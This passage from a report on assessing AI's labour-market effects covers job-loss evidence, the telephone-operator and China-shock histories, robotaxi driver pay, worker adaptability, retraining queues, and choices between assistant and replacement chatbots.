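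Comparing the bad end of that range, a 5% loss, with full conversion requires an estimate of how much more the exposed group used AI. The estimate here assumes that hours of use rise in proportion to exposure. A 5% loss then equals 0.39 of a job for each full-time job's worth of AI use, which implies that the exposed group did about 13 more hours in every hundred with AI (5.0 / 0.39). Full conversion, at 0.36 of a job, would have eliminated about 4.6% of the group's jobs (12.8 × 0.36). Because the data allow a loss of 5%, they can't rule out full conversion. A similar comparison, based on a design by Bharat Chandar, allows a loss of 0.45 of a job against a benchmark of 0.35.

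The margin in the Budget Lab case is thin. Other versions of the calculation give between 0.37 and 0.39, and if AI use rose just over 10% more steeply with exposure than Meng and Chen assume, the same data would rule out full conversion. Meng and Chen also made several of their choices after seeing the results. The results are not evidence that full conversion happened, since the central estimate is a small gain. Even full conversion would affect only about 2% of jobs nationally, because the time savings are small so far. The exercise does show that a study can find no effect on jobs and still be unable to rule out that all the time saved turned into job losses.

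Job losses are harder to attribute to a tool in a small workplace. If a law firm with six paralegals loses one, its paralegal staff falls by 17%, but no comparison could show whether the drafting tool was responsible.

### Official job counts and layoff announcements

Employment in 18 AI-exposed occupations fell 0.2% in a year while total employment rose 0.8%, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures of May 2026. Comparing the two looks like a simple test of whether AI caused job losses. The gap of one percentage point equals about 100,000 of the group's 10 million jobs. Bloomberg Tax reported that it was the second year of heavy losses in several of these occupations, led by customer service representatives and some types of secretaries and salespeople.

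This comparison fails most of the steps above as a test of cause. The comparison group is everyone else, including nurses and builders, whose employers face different conditions. Companies were replacing secretaries with office software long before ChatGPT, so the earlier trend matters a great deal. The figures don't separate beginners from experienced staff or hiring from dismissals, and they stop in May 2025. Leaving out medical secretaries to get a steeper fall weakens the test further, because it excludes an occupation for having grown. A sceptic could equally exclude customer service representatives to make the fall look smaller.

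Layoff counts are weak evidence that AI caused job losses. Challenger counted roughly 21,000 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in November 2026, more than 16 times the October figure, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The total for the first eleven months was 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts. The monthly count can jump when a few large companies announce plans, even without a similar jump in AI's ability to replace workers, and some of those plans, such as Procter & Gamble's, run for years.

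The count can be too high because employers have reasons to blame AI, as the opening section described. Sam Altman of OpenAI has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, though he also has an interest in people not blaming AI. Some companies cut staff to free up cash for AI investment, so AI is the reason for the cuts but no tool has taken over the work. Planned cuts may also never happen.

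The count of job cuts attributed to AI can also be too low, because it leaves out unfilled posts and freelancers' lost commissions. In the payroll study, nearly all the harm came from hires that were never made. A small employer that lets two clerks go makes no announcement, and an employer that expects trouble from a union may prefer to cite economic conditions. Challenger and Lightcast have proposed taking an employer's claim about AI seriously only if its plan names the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). This is a sensible minimum, because an assessor can then at least check whether the tool does that work.

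### Good evidence for one tool in one occupation

The best design introduces the tool in stages, as the company did in the study of the call-centre assistant. A company with several support centres could choose at random the order in which they get the chatbot, so that managers can't send it first to the centre they already wanted to shrink. If the company won't choose at random, it can at least fix the order in advance and record the reasons for it.

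Each month, the employer would record the number of agents at each centre, their hours, and how many were hired, how many were dismissed and how many resigned, split by age and length of service. The count would include contractors' staff, whose jobs may be cut first. The developer would supply the number of enquiries the chatbot settled without a person. If employment falls most at the centres where the chatbot settles the most enquiries, and the fall begins after the chatbot is introduced, that is strong evidence that the chatbot caused the job losses.

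The comparison works only if the centres do not affect one another. If the company moves displaced agents to centres still waiting for the chatbot, those centres grow and the comparison overstates the chatbot's effect. If the chatbot takes calls from the whole country, the waiting centres lose work too and the comparison understates its effect.

Before starting, the assessor should check whether the test could detect a loss as large as the one forecast. For the support centre, the forecast was that 77 of 100 agents would remain. If staffing at similar centres normally varies by about five agents from year to year, a loss of 23 will stand out. A loss of three would be hard to distinguish from normal variation, so a result of "no effect" would be little evidence that the tool hadn't caused it.

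Many employers have only one site, and some won't share their records. The next best comparison is with the same occupation at nearby employers that haven't bought the tool, and with jobs at the same employer that the tool doesn't affect. A union can collect some of this information itself by asking members when the tool arrived, which tasks it took over and which jobs the employer has left unfilled. The union needs to start early, because few people will remember two years later how many beginners their team used to hire.

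## Finding where the losses fall

Suppose a test shows that a chatbot eliminated 23 of the 100 jobs at a support centre. The harm depends on who those 23 agents are and what other work they can get. People often call a loss like this localised, which can mean it falls on one occupation, one place, one age group or one employer. A loss can be local in one of these senses and widespread in another. American translators, for example, share an occupation but live all over the country, so no town council would have noticed their losses.

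The first measure of a local loss is the number of jobs lost divided by all the jobs within commuting distance. In a town with 8,000 jobs, losing 23 is a loss of 0.3%. If the town has five call centres that each lose 23 jobs after buying the same developer's chatbot, the total is 115 jobs, or 1.4%, and the agents all look for the same kind of work at once. No single employer would see this coming, but the developer could, because it knows which centres bought the chatbot.

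For an employer, the loss is the share of its staff who lose work, and it also matters whether other employers nearby hire for the same occupation. For an occupation or an age group, the count also includes people whom employers would otherwise have hired. These shares don't measure how well people will cope, which depends on their age, their savings and the similar jobs within reach.

### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

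In the early 1900s, an operator connected each telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. By 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Switching by hand became harder as the network grew, because every new subscriber could call all the existing ones. AT&T's regional companies therefore began installing mechanical switches, which let callers dial numbers themselves. By 1940 mechanical switches served over half the network.

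Telephone companies converted to dial service one city or exchange at a time, so economists could measure the effect. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) dates each conversion using AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. It concentrates on 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually converted at once. Of these, 261 converted before the 1940 census. The paper compares the change in young women's employment in those cities with the change in cities that kept their operators.

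Larger cities tended to change earlier, so the comparison allows for different trends in large and small cities. Some of the remaining variation in timing was close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. In the decades before the change, employment, marriage and school enrolment followed similar trends in both groups of cities.

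After a city switched to dial telephone service, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. This removed nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Many more lost a possible first job, because up to 40% of operators left each year and the companies were always hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the switch may have closed off entry-level jobs for 10% to 15% of the most affected cohorts.

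Later cohorts of young women were nevertheless as likely to have a job as earlier ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) estimated that telephone operation's share of young women's jobs fell by 1.52 percentage points. Secretarial work's share rose by 0.54 points and restaurant work's by 0.83, together offsetting 90% of the loss. Women in their early twenties often took secretarial jobs with similar pay, while teenagers were more likely to take lower-paid work such as waitressing.

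This finding of no effect on employment is somewhat uncertain. The earlier version could rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs with slightly less than 90% confidence, below the 95% that economists usually require, although other checks also gave estimates near zero. Young women's employment did fall in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and manufacturing cities, where most employers wanted men, also adjusted less well.

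The women who were already operators when the switches arrived did worse. They were hard to find ten years later because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch, where users had linked women's records across censuses. The researchers matched each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood, then compared operators in cities that adopted the switches with those in cities that did not.

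Ten years later, women who had been operators in the cities that changed were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators than those in other cities. Few had found other jobs in the telephone industry or on private switchboards. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working. Among women of all ages who still had jobs, those from the cities that changed were in occupations that paid about 5% less, and they were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. They were also more likely to have moved away. The census did not ask about income until 1940, so the pay figures use typical earnings in each occupation and would miss a pay cut within an occupation.

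A US government survey from the time followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs elsewhere, and the rest, about a third, had no reported job. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

The heaviest losses fell on the older minority of operators who had made a career of the work. An official could not have seen this harm in the city's employment rate, because new jobs replaced the old ones and mostly went to other people. The typical age of operators would also have misled the official, since most were young and the young ones adapted.

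AI could harm workers less than mechanical switching did, because most AI tools take over only part of a job and many employers use them. Call switching was almost the whole of an operator's job, and one company employed most operators. But AI could also do more harm, because a support centre can switch on a chatbot much faster than AT&T could rewire a city. Each exchange needed two or three years of preparation, and newspapers reported the plans, so young women had time to choose other training. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Feigenbaum and Gross thought it unlikely that 2% of local jobs would ever disappear with less warning than that.

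### Drivers in cities with robotaxis

Robotaxis are also arriving city by city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its driverless service to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Like freelance translators, Uber and Lyft drivers can lose income through less work or lower rates.

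The most detailed figures come from Gridwise, a company that sells data on gig workers' pay and therefore benefits from reports that attract attention. It compares human drivers in five robotaxi cities with drivers nationwide. Gridwise warns that this comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other factors in those markets.

The table combines three sets of its figures. The changes to July 2025 come from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, and those to late 2025 come from The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. The last column, from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, shows the change in the fee rate, the share of the fare that Uber or Lyft keeps.

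| City | Hourly pay, year to July 2025 | Hourly pay, year to late 2025 | Platform fee rate, second quarter 2024 to second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| Austin | −5.3% | No fall | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | Not covered | No fall | −28.7% |
| Nationwide | +1.0% | +1.8% | +6.9% |

Drivers in the robotaxi cities also had fewer passengers. Gridwise (2026) reported that in data to late 2025, trips per hour fell 5.3% in the five cities and 2.6% nationwide. In Los Angeles, they fell nearly 10%.

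An assessor needs data on hours as well as pay. According to Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?*, drivers' hourly pay in San Francisco fell 6.9% in the year to July 2025, but their monthly earnings rose 7.8%. If both figures are right, drivers worked roughly 16% more hours (1.078 / 0.931 ≈ 1.16). In Los Angeles, monthly earnings fell 18.4%.

In the newest data, which run to mid-2026, the platforms seem to be absorbing some of the loss in San Francisco. The median fare there was $16.95, the same as two years earlier, but the platform's median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Across the five cities, bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip while incentive payments fell from $0.41 to $0.18. Uber and Lyft may be taking less to keep their drivers while they compete with Waymo. Drivers can't count on this lasting, since a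 platform can withdraw a bonus more easily than it can cut the basic rate. Average earnings also leave out anyone who has stopped driving.

Los Angeles drivers have had less of this protection. The fee rate there has hardly changed, and drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). That could mean that drivers can't find enough trips or that some have moved to other work, which are very different outcomes for them.

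Robotaxis may not have caused all of these falls. In Austin, hourly pay fell 5.3% in the year to July 2025, when Waymo had only about 100 cars in the city. Experienced Austin drivers told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had dropped by 30–40% and mostly blamed Waymo, but the average fall in Gridwise's data was much smaller. In Atlanta, a drivers' union said in August 2026 that robotaxis were pushing down pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). Gridwise, however, had found no fall in hourly pay there by late 2025.

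A better test would compare neighbourhoods with and without robotaxis in the same city, month by month, though drivers who move between them would make the difference harder to measure.

National averages will be a poor measure of these drivers' losses for some time. S&P Global projects that robotaxis will provide about 10% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and match human drivers around 2041, according to Quartz's *Autonomous vehicles disrupt rideshare economy*. Quartz also notes that many drivers have car loans and insurance to pay. A driver who loses a tenth of their fares may therefore lose much more than a tenth of their income after costs. Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). Before treating these jobs as replacements, a city would need to know how many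 there are and what they pay.

### Exposed workers who would struggle to move

Telephone operators and drivers show what to look for after a tool arrives. To find vulnerable groups beforehand, Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rated 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the US workforce, on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. They call this adaptive capacity, and it has four parts:

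- **Savings** are the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debts.
- **Age** is the share of workers who are 55 or older.
- **Local jobs** are the number of jobs per square mile in the areas where the occupation's workers tend to live.
- **Transferable skills** measure how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.

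Research on earlier job losses supports each part, though not equally well. In one American study that Manning and Aguirre cite, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new jobs than those aged 35 to 44. Savings let people keep paying their bills and search longer, but most studies find little or no improvement in the wages of the job they eventually get.

Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and ranked the occupations from 0 to 100%. They then compared the ranking with the 2023 exposure scores from the team led by OpenAI. Exposed workers were better placed than average to adapt. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, such as marketing manager and financial analyst.

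Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, were in both the most exposed quarter and the quarter with the least adaptive capacity. They work in only ten occupations, and office clerks (2.5 million), general secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and medical secretaries (831,000) account for more than four-fifths of them. A community college or union could therefore reach most of these people by working with those three occupations.

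The 6.1 million is a count of people who would probably struggle if AI took their jobs. Manning and Aguirre stress that it is not a forecast of job losses. It leaves out interpreters and translators, who have an exposure score of 82%, because their adaptive capacity ranks at 29%, just above the bottom-quarter cut-off. Occupation averages also hide differences between workers. A 60-year-old secretary with no savings and a 30-year-old secretary with a year's pay in the bank get the same score, although the telephone operators' experience suggests that their prospects differ a great deal.

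The skills measure could also be too optimistic. A payroll clerk's skills match those of many other office jobs, but if AI takes work from those jobs as well, the match won't help the clerk much. Manning and Aguirre weight the measure by official job projections, which have missed large changes before, as with translators. The section on absorption discusses whether the rest of the economy can employ people like this clerk.

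Manning and Aguirre found that the share of workers who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to change jobs ranges from 2.4% to 6.9% across 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, and averages 3.9%. Nine in ten areas fall between 3.1% and 5.2%, so no region stands out. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

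*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, by Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, ranks places by the jobs they could lose. It projects that 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs, about 6%, are at risk over the next two to five years. The estimate ranges from 2.7 million if employers adopt AI slowly to 19.5 million if they adopt it quickly. Digital Planet expects technology and research centres such as San Jose, Washington, Durham and San Francisco to lose the largest shares of their jobs, and big cities to lose the largest numbers. New York could lose more than 600,000.

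These projections rest on strong assumptions. Digital Planet combined three existing exposure scores, giving the most weight to one that rates tasks (*Methodology for AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk*). It also used records of how people work with AI to estimate job losses, assuming that each extra percentage point of automation in a job removes 0.75 points of employment. The index deliberately leaves out any new jobs that AI creates. Meng and Chen estimate that even if all the time saved so far were converted into job cuts, only about 2% of jobs would be lost.

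San Jose is near the top of Digital Planet's list, but only 2.9% of its workers are in Manning and Aguirre's vulnerable group, well below average. Both findings can be right, because San Jose has many software developers whose work AI can do but who also have savings and other employers nearby. Manning and Aguirre's figures would be more useful to a state deciding where to spend money on income support or retraining, while Digital Planet's would be more useful to a city forecasting its tax revenue.

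### A checklist for one tool

National rankings can suggest where to look, but they can't identify the people whom one tool affects. A developer, employer, union or council can find them by working through these steps:

1. List everyone whose work the tool takes, including contractors' staff and freelancers, and estimate how many beginners the employer would otherwise have hired.
2. Find out where they live, and divide the expected losses by all the jobs within commuting distance. Add losses at other local employers that are buying the same kind of tool.
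3. Record the age and length of service of the people affected, and don't rely on the typical age in the occupation.
4. Ask, anonymously, how many months they could manage without pay and whether they have debts tied to the job, such as a car loan.
5. Count current vacancies for similar work within commuting distance, note the pay, and cross out any jobs that a similar tool is likely to take.
6. Check whether any other employer nearby hires for the same occupation. If none does, even experienced workers will probably have to change occupation or move.
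7. Get permission to contact people after they leave, and ask about their work and pay after one year and again after several years.

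## Judging whether the rest of the economy can absorb the displaced workers

Someone who loses work to a field-specific tool often needs a job in another field. How easily they find one depends on how many other people are looking and on whether AI is also displacing workers from the jobs they could move to. People who think local losses are manageable assume that few others are looking and that those jobs are safe from AI.

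### Why losses in one field should be easier to handle

When one occupation shrinks, employers in other fields keep hiring, which greatly reduces the cost of losing a job. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter followed American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. These men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings on average when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. With unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, the lower figure is the better guide for now, though it is still a serious loss for a household.

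Wages in other fields should hardly change, because the displaced workers who move there are few compared with the people already working there. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) assumes that employers in the rest of the economy employ 1.5% more workers when wages fall by 1%. On that assumption, if AI displaced 1% of all workers and they all found jobs elsewhere, wages there would fall by about 0.7%. If it displaced 10%, wages would fall by about 7%.

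Training places are also easier to find when few people need them. In the 2024 programme year, 37,119 displaced Americans received training under the main federal workforce law. The number of interpreters and translators has been falling by about 2,200 a year, and training that many more people annually would expand the programme by 6%. Training the 6.1 million people whom Manning and Aguirre judged both highly exposed and badly placed to move would take 164 times as many places as the programme filled that year. Most people find work without this programme, so the comparison shows only the scale of the problem.

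Public budgets can cover the cost of job losses in one field because everyone else keeps paying tax. If many fields lost jobs at once, governments would pay more in benefits while collecting less tax from wages. Anthropic (2026) points out in its Economic Policy Framework that taxes on labour are substantially higher than taxes on capital. Tax revenue therefore shrinks as a share of the economy when income shifts from workers to the owners of technology.

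### How a crowded retraining system slows everyone down

Levy Yeyati's model, published in November 2026, compares slow and fast adoption of the same amount of automation. In both versions, AI eventually takes over 35% of all work and has already taken a tenth of that at the start, so workers equal to 31.5% of the workforce have yet to lose their jobs. Job losses start slowly, peak in the middle and tail off. In the slow version, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and job losses peak at 2.6% of the workforce a year. In the fast version, adoption takes 4.4 years and job losses peak at 8.75% a year.

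Displaced workers need instructors, course places, licences and advice before they can start again, and the supply of these is limited. The number who get into new work each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

U is the number of people waiting, and Z is capacity, the most people the system can move into work in a year. ρ (rho) is the rate at which each person would move into work without crowding. Levy Yeyati sets it at 1.26 a year, using American records of how quickly displaced workers finished training and were then in work. That implies each person would take about nine and a half months on average.

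When few people are waiting, M is close to ρU, so almost everyone moves at full speed. As the queue grows, M approaches Z, and adding more people mostly makes the queue longer. Dividing M by U gives each person's rate of getting through:

r = ρ × (1 − e^(−x)) / x, where x = ρU/Z

The model covers a whole economy, but the same formula can apply to a town. Suppose local colleges and job centres can move at most 100 people a year into new work.

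| People waiting | x | Each person's rate, compared with no crowding | People getting through per year | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 | 10 months |
| 23 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 25 | 11 months |
| 79 | 1 | 0.63 | 63 | 15 months |
| 115 | 1.45 | 0.53 | 77 | 18 months |
| 238 | 3 | 0.32 | 95 | 30 months |

In the previous section, a chatbot eliminated 23 jobs at one support centre and 115 across five centres in one town. An agent from the single centre would wait about 11 months for new work, and an agent from the town with five would wait about 18. These waits assume that the number of people looking for work stays the same. If nobody else started looking, that number would fall and people would find work sooner.

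In the model, displaced workers occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefit or retiring, and they take it if it is worth more to them than staying in the queue. Faster adoption makes staying less attractive because it lengthens the wait and brings more retrained people into the same jobs at once, which pushes down pay. Levy Yeyati estimated how strongly people respond using research on long-term unemployed Americans, in which ten more weeks of unemployment benefit cut their monthly chance of leaving the labour force by about half a percentage point, from 9.3%.

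Levy Yeyati's main result assumes that the economy can absorb displaced workers at up to 2.6% of the workforce a year, the peak rate of job loss in the slow version. In that version, 8.0% of displaced workers leave the labour force persistently, compared with 26.0% in the fast version. These shares equal about 2.5% and 8.2% of the whole workforce. Levy Yeyati adjusted the model until the slow version matched a US survey of displaced workers, so only the 26.0% is a prediction.

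A displaced worker also slows down the other people in the queue. In the slow version, one more displacement at the peak costs that worker 1.22 years of average earnings and costs the others in the queue a combined 1.29 years. The same job loss five years later would cost the others 0.46 years. An employer doesn't pay the cost to the others, so it may introduce a tool during the peak even when waiting would be better for society.

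Faster adoption can still be worthwhile, because the benefits of AI also arrive sooner. In the model, faster adoption is better overall if AI eventually raises labour productivity by more than 7.2%. Levy Yeyati compares this threshold with gains of 4.1% and 9.4% derived from OECD estimates.

### The assumptions behind the 26%

Nobody has measured capacity, and the result depends heavily on it. If capacity were half as large, 24.4% of displaced workers would leave the labour force even in the slow version, and 45.3% would in the fast one. If AI eventually took over 25% of work instead of 35%, the threshold, meaning the productivity gain needed to justify the fast version, would fall from 7.2% to 3.8%. Letting capacity grow by 5% a year lowers the threshold only from 7.2% to 6.5%. Levy Yeyati also chose the shape of the completions formula rather than estimating it, although a different formula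 with the same ceiling gives a similar threshold (7.4%).

The model also assumes that AI does not directly affect productivity in the jobs that displaced workers move to. It would be too pessimistic if AI made a hospital more productive and the hospital hired more people as a result, and too optimistic if AI took over work in the new jobs as well.

A single narrow tool displaces far less than 31.5% of the workforce, so the model gives no reason to expect a national queue for retraining. A town can still have a long queue, because workers who cannot move cannot take an empty place on a nursing course three states away.

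### Many tools on one underlying model

A hospital's scribe, a law firm's drafting tool and a company's support chatbot may all run on the same general-purpose model. When the model's developer releases a stronger version, all of them can improve within weeks. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) describes similar gains in finance, law, translation and many other fields over four years.

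Suppose one field loses 0.25% of all jobs every year, about 380,000 jobs in the United States. With a national capacity of 2.6% of the workforce, the queue formula gives x = 0.1 and an average wait of about ten months. If ten fields each lose jobs at this rate at the same time, x settles at just over 3 and the wait rises to two and a half years. Both calculations leave out people who give up. Ten separate assessments would all miss the longer wait, because each tool displaces as many people as before.

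Stronger AI models can also let each tool do more tasks. In an economic model by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), a tool that takes over a few tasks reduces demand for workers much less than one that takes over the whole job. A support chatbot that starts with password resets and later handles disputed bills is moving towards taking over the whole job.

AI also often threatens the jobs that displaced workers would move to. The review *AI and jobs* warns that measuring risk one occupation at a time ignores whether a worker's alternatives are at risk too. Some occupations are stepping stones between others, so losing many of those jobs would also make it harder for people who had never used the tool to move to other work.

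*Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions* (2026) used data on about 10,000 Egyptian jobs to estimate how many workers at high risk of automation could realistically move to other jobs. It treated a move as realistic if the new job had a lower risk of automation, shared at least three activities with the old one and used at least half of the worker's skills. Only 24.4% of high-risk workers had such a move, with about nine options each, and the other 1,580 had none.

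The count depends on the study's thresholds, and it covers similar jobs rather than vacancies. People also take jobs that have little in common with their old ones. When dial telephones closed off operator jobs, some young women went into restaurant work.

Fields that use the same AI model can still lose jobs at different times. According to SIEPR, AI adoption is concentrated in technology firms and information-heavy sectors such as finance. The Census Bureau's survey finds that about 20% of American firms use AI, and most of them use it narrowly, often in only one or two business functions. Rules also differ between fields. Anyone can use a translation app, but payment rules and insurers still require a doctor in radiology. The objection is therefore strongest for office occupations with few such barriers, and clerks and support agents tend to move between these occupations.

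### Lost wages and lost customers

Local losses can also spread when displaced workers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that sell to the same customers. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings on wages, but all the firms share the sales lost when those workers cut their spending. With five firms, each bears only a fifth of the lost sales that its own layoffs cause, so each automates more than would be best for the five together.

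The effect disappears if displaced workers quickly recover their full income through new jobs or benefits. In past episodes of displacement they have not, and the paper predicts the same for AI, though it has little direct evidence yet. Support centres mostly serve customers who live elsewhere, so in the town with five centres, the lost spending would mostly hurt shops and restaurants, and the centres' managers would hardly notice it.

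### What happened to American manufacturing towns

Import competition from China caused the best-studied example of lasting local job losses. Imports surged after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that this competition eliminated 1.5 to 2 million U.S. manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. The loss was modest for the country as a whole but heavy in places that made goods such as furniture and textiles.

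Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, by how much competition their industries faced. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, a zone had lost one in seven of its manufacturing workers by 2019. Few of these workers moved to other places or industries, although economists had expected them to. People in the exposed zones became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere. Family ties, the cost of moving and job losses in similar places may explain this.

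By 2013, the places that lost manufacturing jobs had fully replaced them with jobs in other industries, such as shops, clinics, schools and restaurants. About two-thirds of net employment growth up to 2019 was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. Most of the new jobs went to young people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used records that follow individual workers and found that the original manufacturing workers never fully recovered their earnings.

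The share of people in work stayed low even as the number of jobs recovered, because the population grew faster. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) reports that 86% of the net loss of manufacturing jobs showed up as a fall in the employment rate. The damage was worst in places with few graduates and a narrow range of industries.

Fewer young people entering manufacturing accounted for 56% of the long-run decline in manufacturing jobs in the exposed places. The payroll studies of AI also point mainly to reduced hiring.

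There are also reasons to expect AI to do less local damage. Manning and Aguirre found vulnerable office workers spread fairly evenly across the country, whereas factories were clustered. Manufacturing workers who had been in the top third of earners had nearly caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019, while employment fell sharply among those in the bottom third. A well-paid analyst may therefore recover as the better-paid factory workers did, but an office clerk in a small town seems less likely to.

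Researchers at Anthropic note that economists still debate how many jobs the China shock eliminated, so these figures are also less certain than they appear. They also cite a well-known forecast that about a quarter of American jobs could move abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

### Slow institutions or a general substitute for labour

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects the economy. Firms have to reorganise their work, and professions have to rewrite their rules, before a capable model changes how many people they employ. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. If they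 are right, AI will reach different fields at different times, and workers displaced from one field will find others still hiring.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but that future jobs will be radically different and people will have to adapt a great deal. He allows that the framework could prove wrong if there is a sudden break, for example from self-improving AI. Kapoor and colleagues also want serious institutional reform and object to preserving existing jobs and rules for their own sake.

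Anthropic's framework of June 2026 is about what to do if absorption fails. It warns that AI may become a general substitute for human labour across most of the economy. Retraining, job matching and help with moving might then be unable to restore full employment, because there would not be enough jobs to retrain for. The framework describes three scenarios:

| Unemployment | What Anthropic expects |
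|---|---|
| About 5% | The headline figures look normal, but AI automates tasks in many occupations at once and steadily reduces the value of workers' skills. |
| About 10% | Job searches stretch from months into years, and communities lose steady jobs faster than new ones appear. |
| Above any historical peak | Output reaches records while many people stop looking for work, and the link between work and income weakens or breaks. |

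Anthropic does not say how likely each scenario is. Its recommendations assume only the spread of AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year. At the 10% level, Anthropic would support government rules that slow displacement, provided they apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Anthropic sells this technology, so it has an interest in rules that also bind its competitors. Levy Yeyati's model gives an independent reason to care about the pace of displacement.

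So far, the evidence fits the slower view. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant impact from AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). That is weak evidence against the framework's warning, which concerns what happens if AI can do most work. Autor and Thompson similarly distinguish between a future in which people struggle to move from old work to new and one in which human expertise loses its economic value. An assessor can plan for the first with training and job placement, but in the second, people would need another source of income.

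### Signs that local losses are becoming general

Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger, and says governments should also watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and workers' share of national income. The unemployment rate alone excludes people who stop looking for work. In the fast version of Levy Yeyati's model, about a quarter of displaced workers would eventually be left out of it for this reason.

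A council, union or employer can look for these signs nearer home:

- **AI reaches the next job too.** Employers start using AI tools in the occupations that displaced workers most often move into, and advertise fewer vacancies there.
- **Retraining takes longer.** Courses have waiting lists, and a smaller share of people who finish are in work six months later.
- **Pay falls in the jobs that take people in.** Starting pay in shops, care homes or warehouses drops behind pay in places with few displaced workers.
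- **People stop looking.** More people in their fifties retire early or claim disability benefit, and fewer adults under 55 are working or looking for work.
- **Unconnected places lose the same jobs.** Office employment falls in the same few months in towns that share no employer or industry.

A recession can produce most of these signs, but it usually lowers output as well as employment. If output keeps growing while people in many fields lose work, automation is a more likely cause, and waiting for a recovery is less likely to bring the jobs back.

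Comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones also becomes less reliable as job losses spread, because displaced workers push down pay in the jobs they move into. An assessor should therefore compare each group's employment and pay with its own past levels as well as with the other group's.

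## Introducing the tool so that workers can stay

How many workers can keep their jobs when an AI tool is introduced depends on what the tool does and on demand. It also depends on choices the developer and employer make, mostly before the tool goes live.

### Assist or replace, and which tasks first

The developer usually decides first whether the tool suggests replies or sends them. If demand does not grow, the support centre needs 87 of its 100 agents with an assistant that suggests replies, and 70 with a chatbot that sends them.

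The assistant has advantages over the chatbot, though an employer that looks only at wages will still choose the chatbot. An agent reads each answer before the customer does, so mistakes are easy to fix, and the employer can stop using the tool at any time because it still has its staff. The call-centre study also found that the assistant helps beginners most. But it doesn't protect jobs permanently, because whenever agents send its suggestions unchanged, the employer learns which replies the tool could have handled alone.

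A developer can let the employer decide, task by task, whether a chatbot works alone or assists a worker. For example, it could reset passwords on its own but only draft replies about disputed bills.

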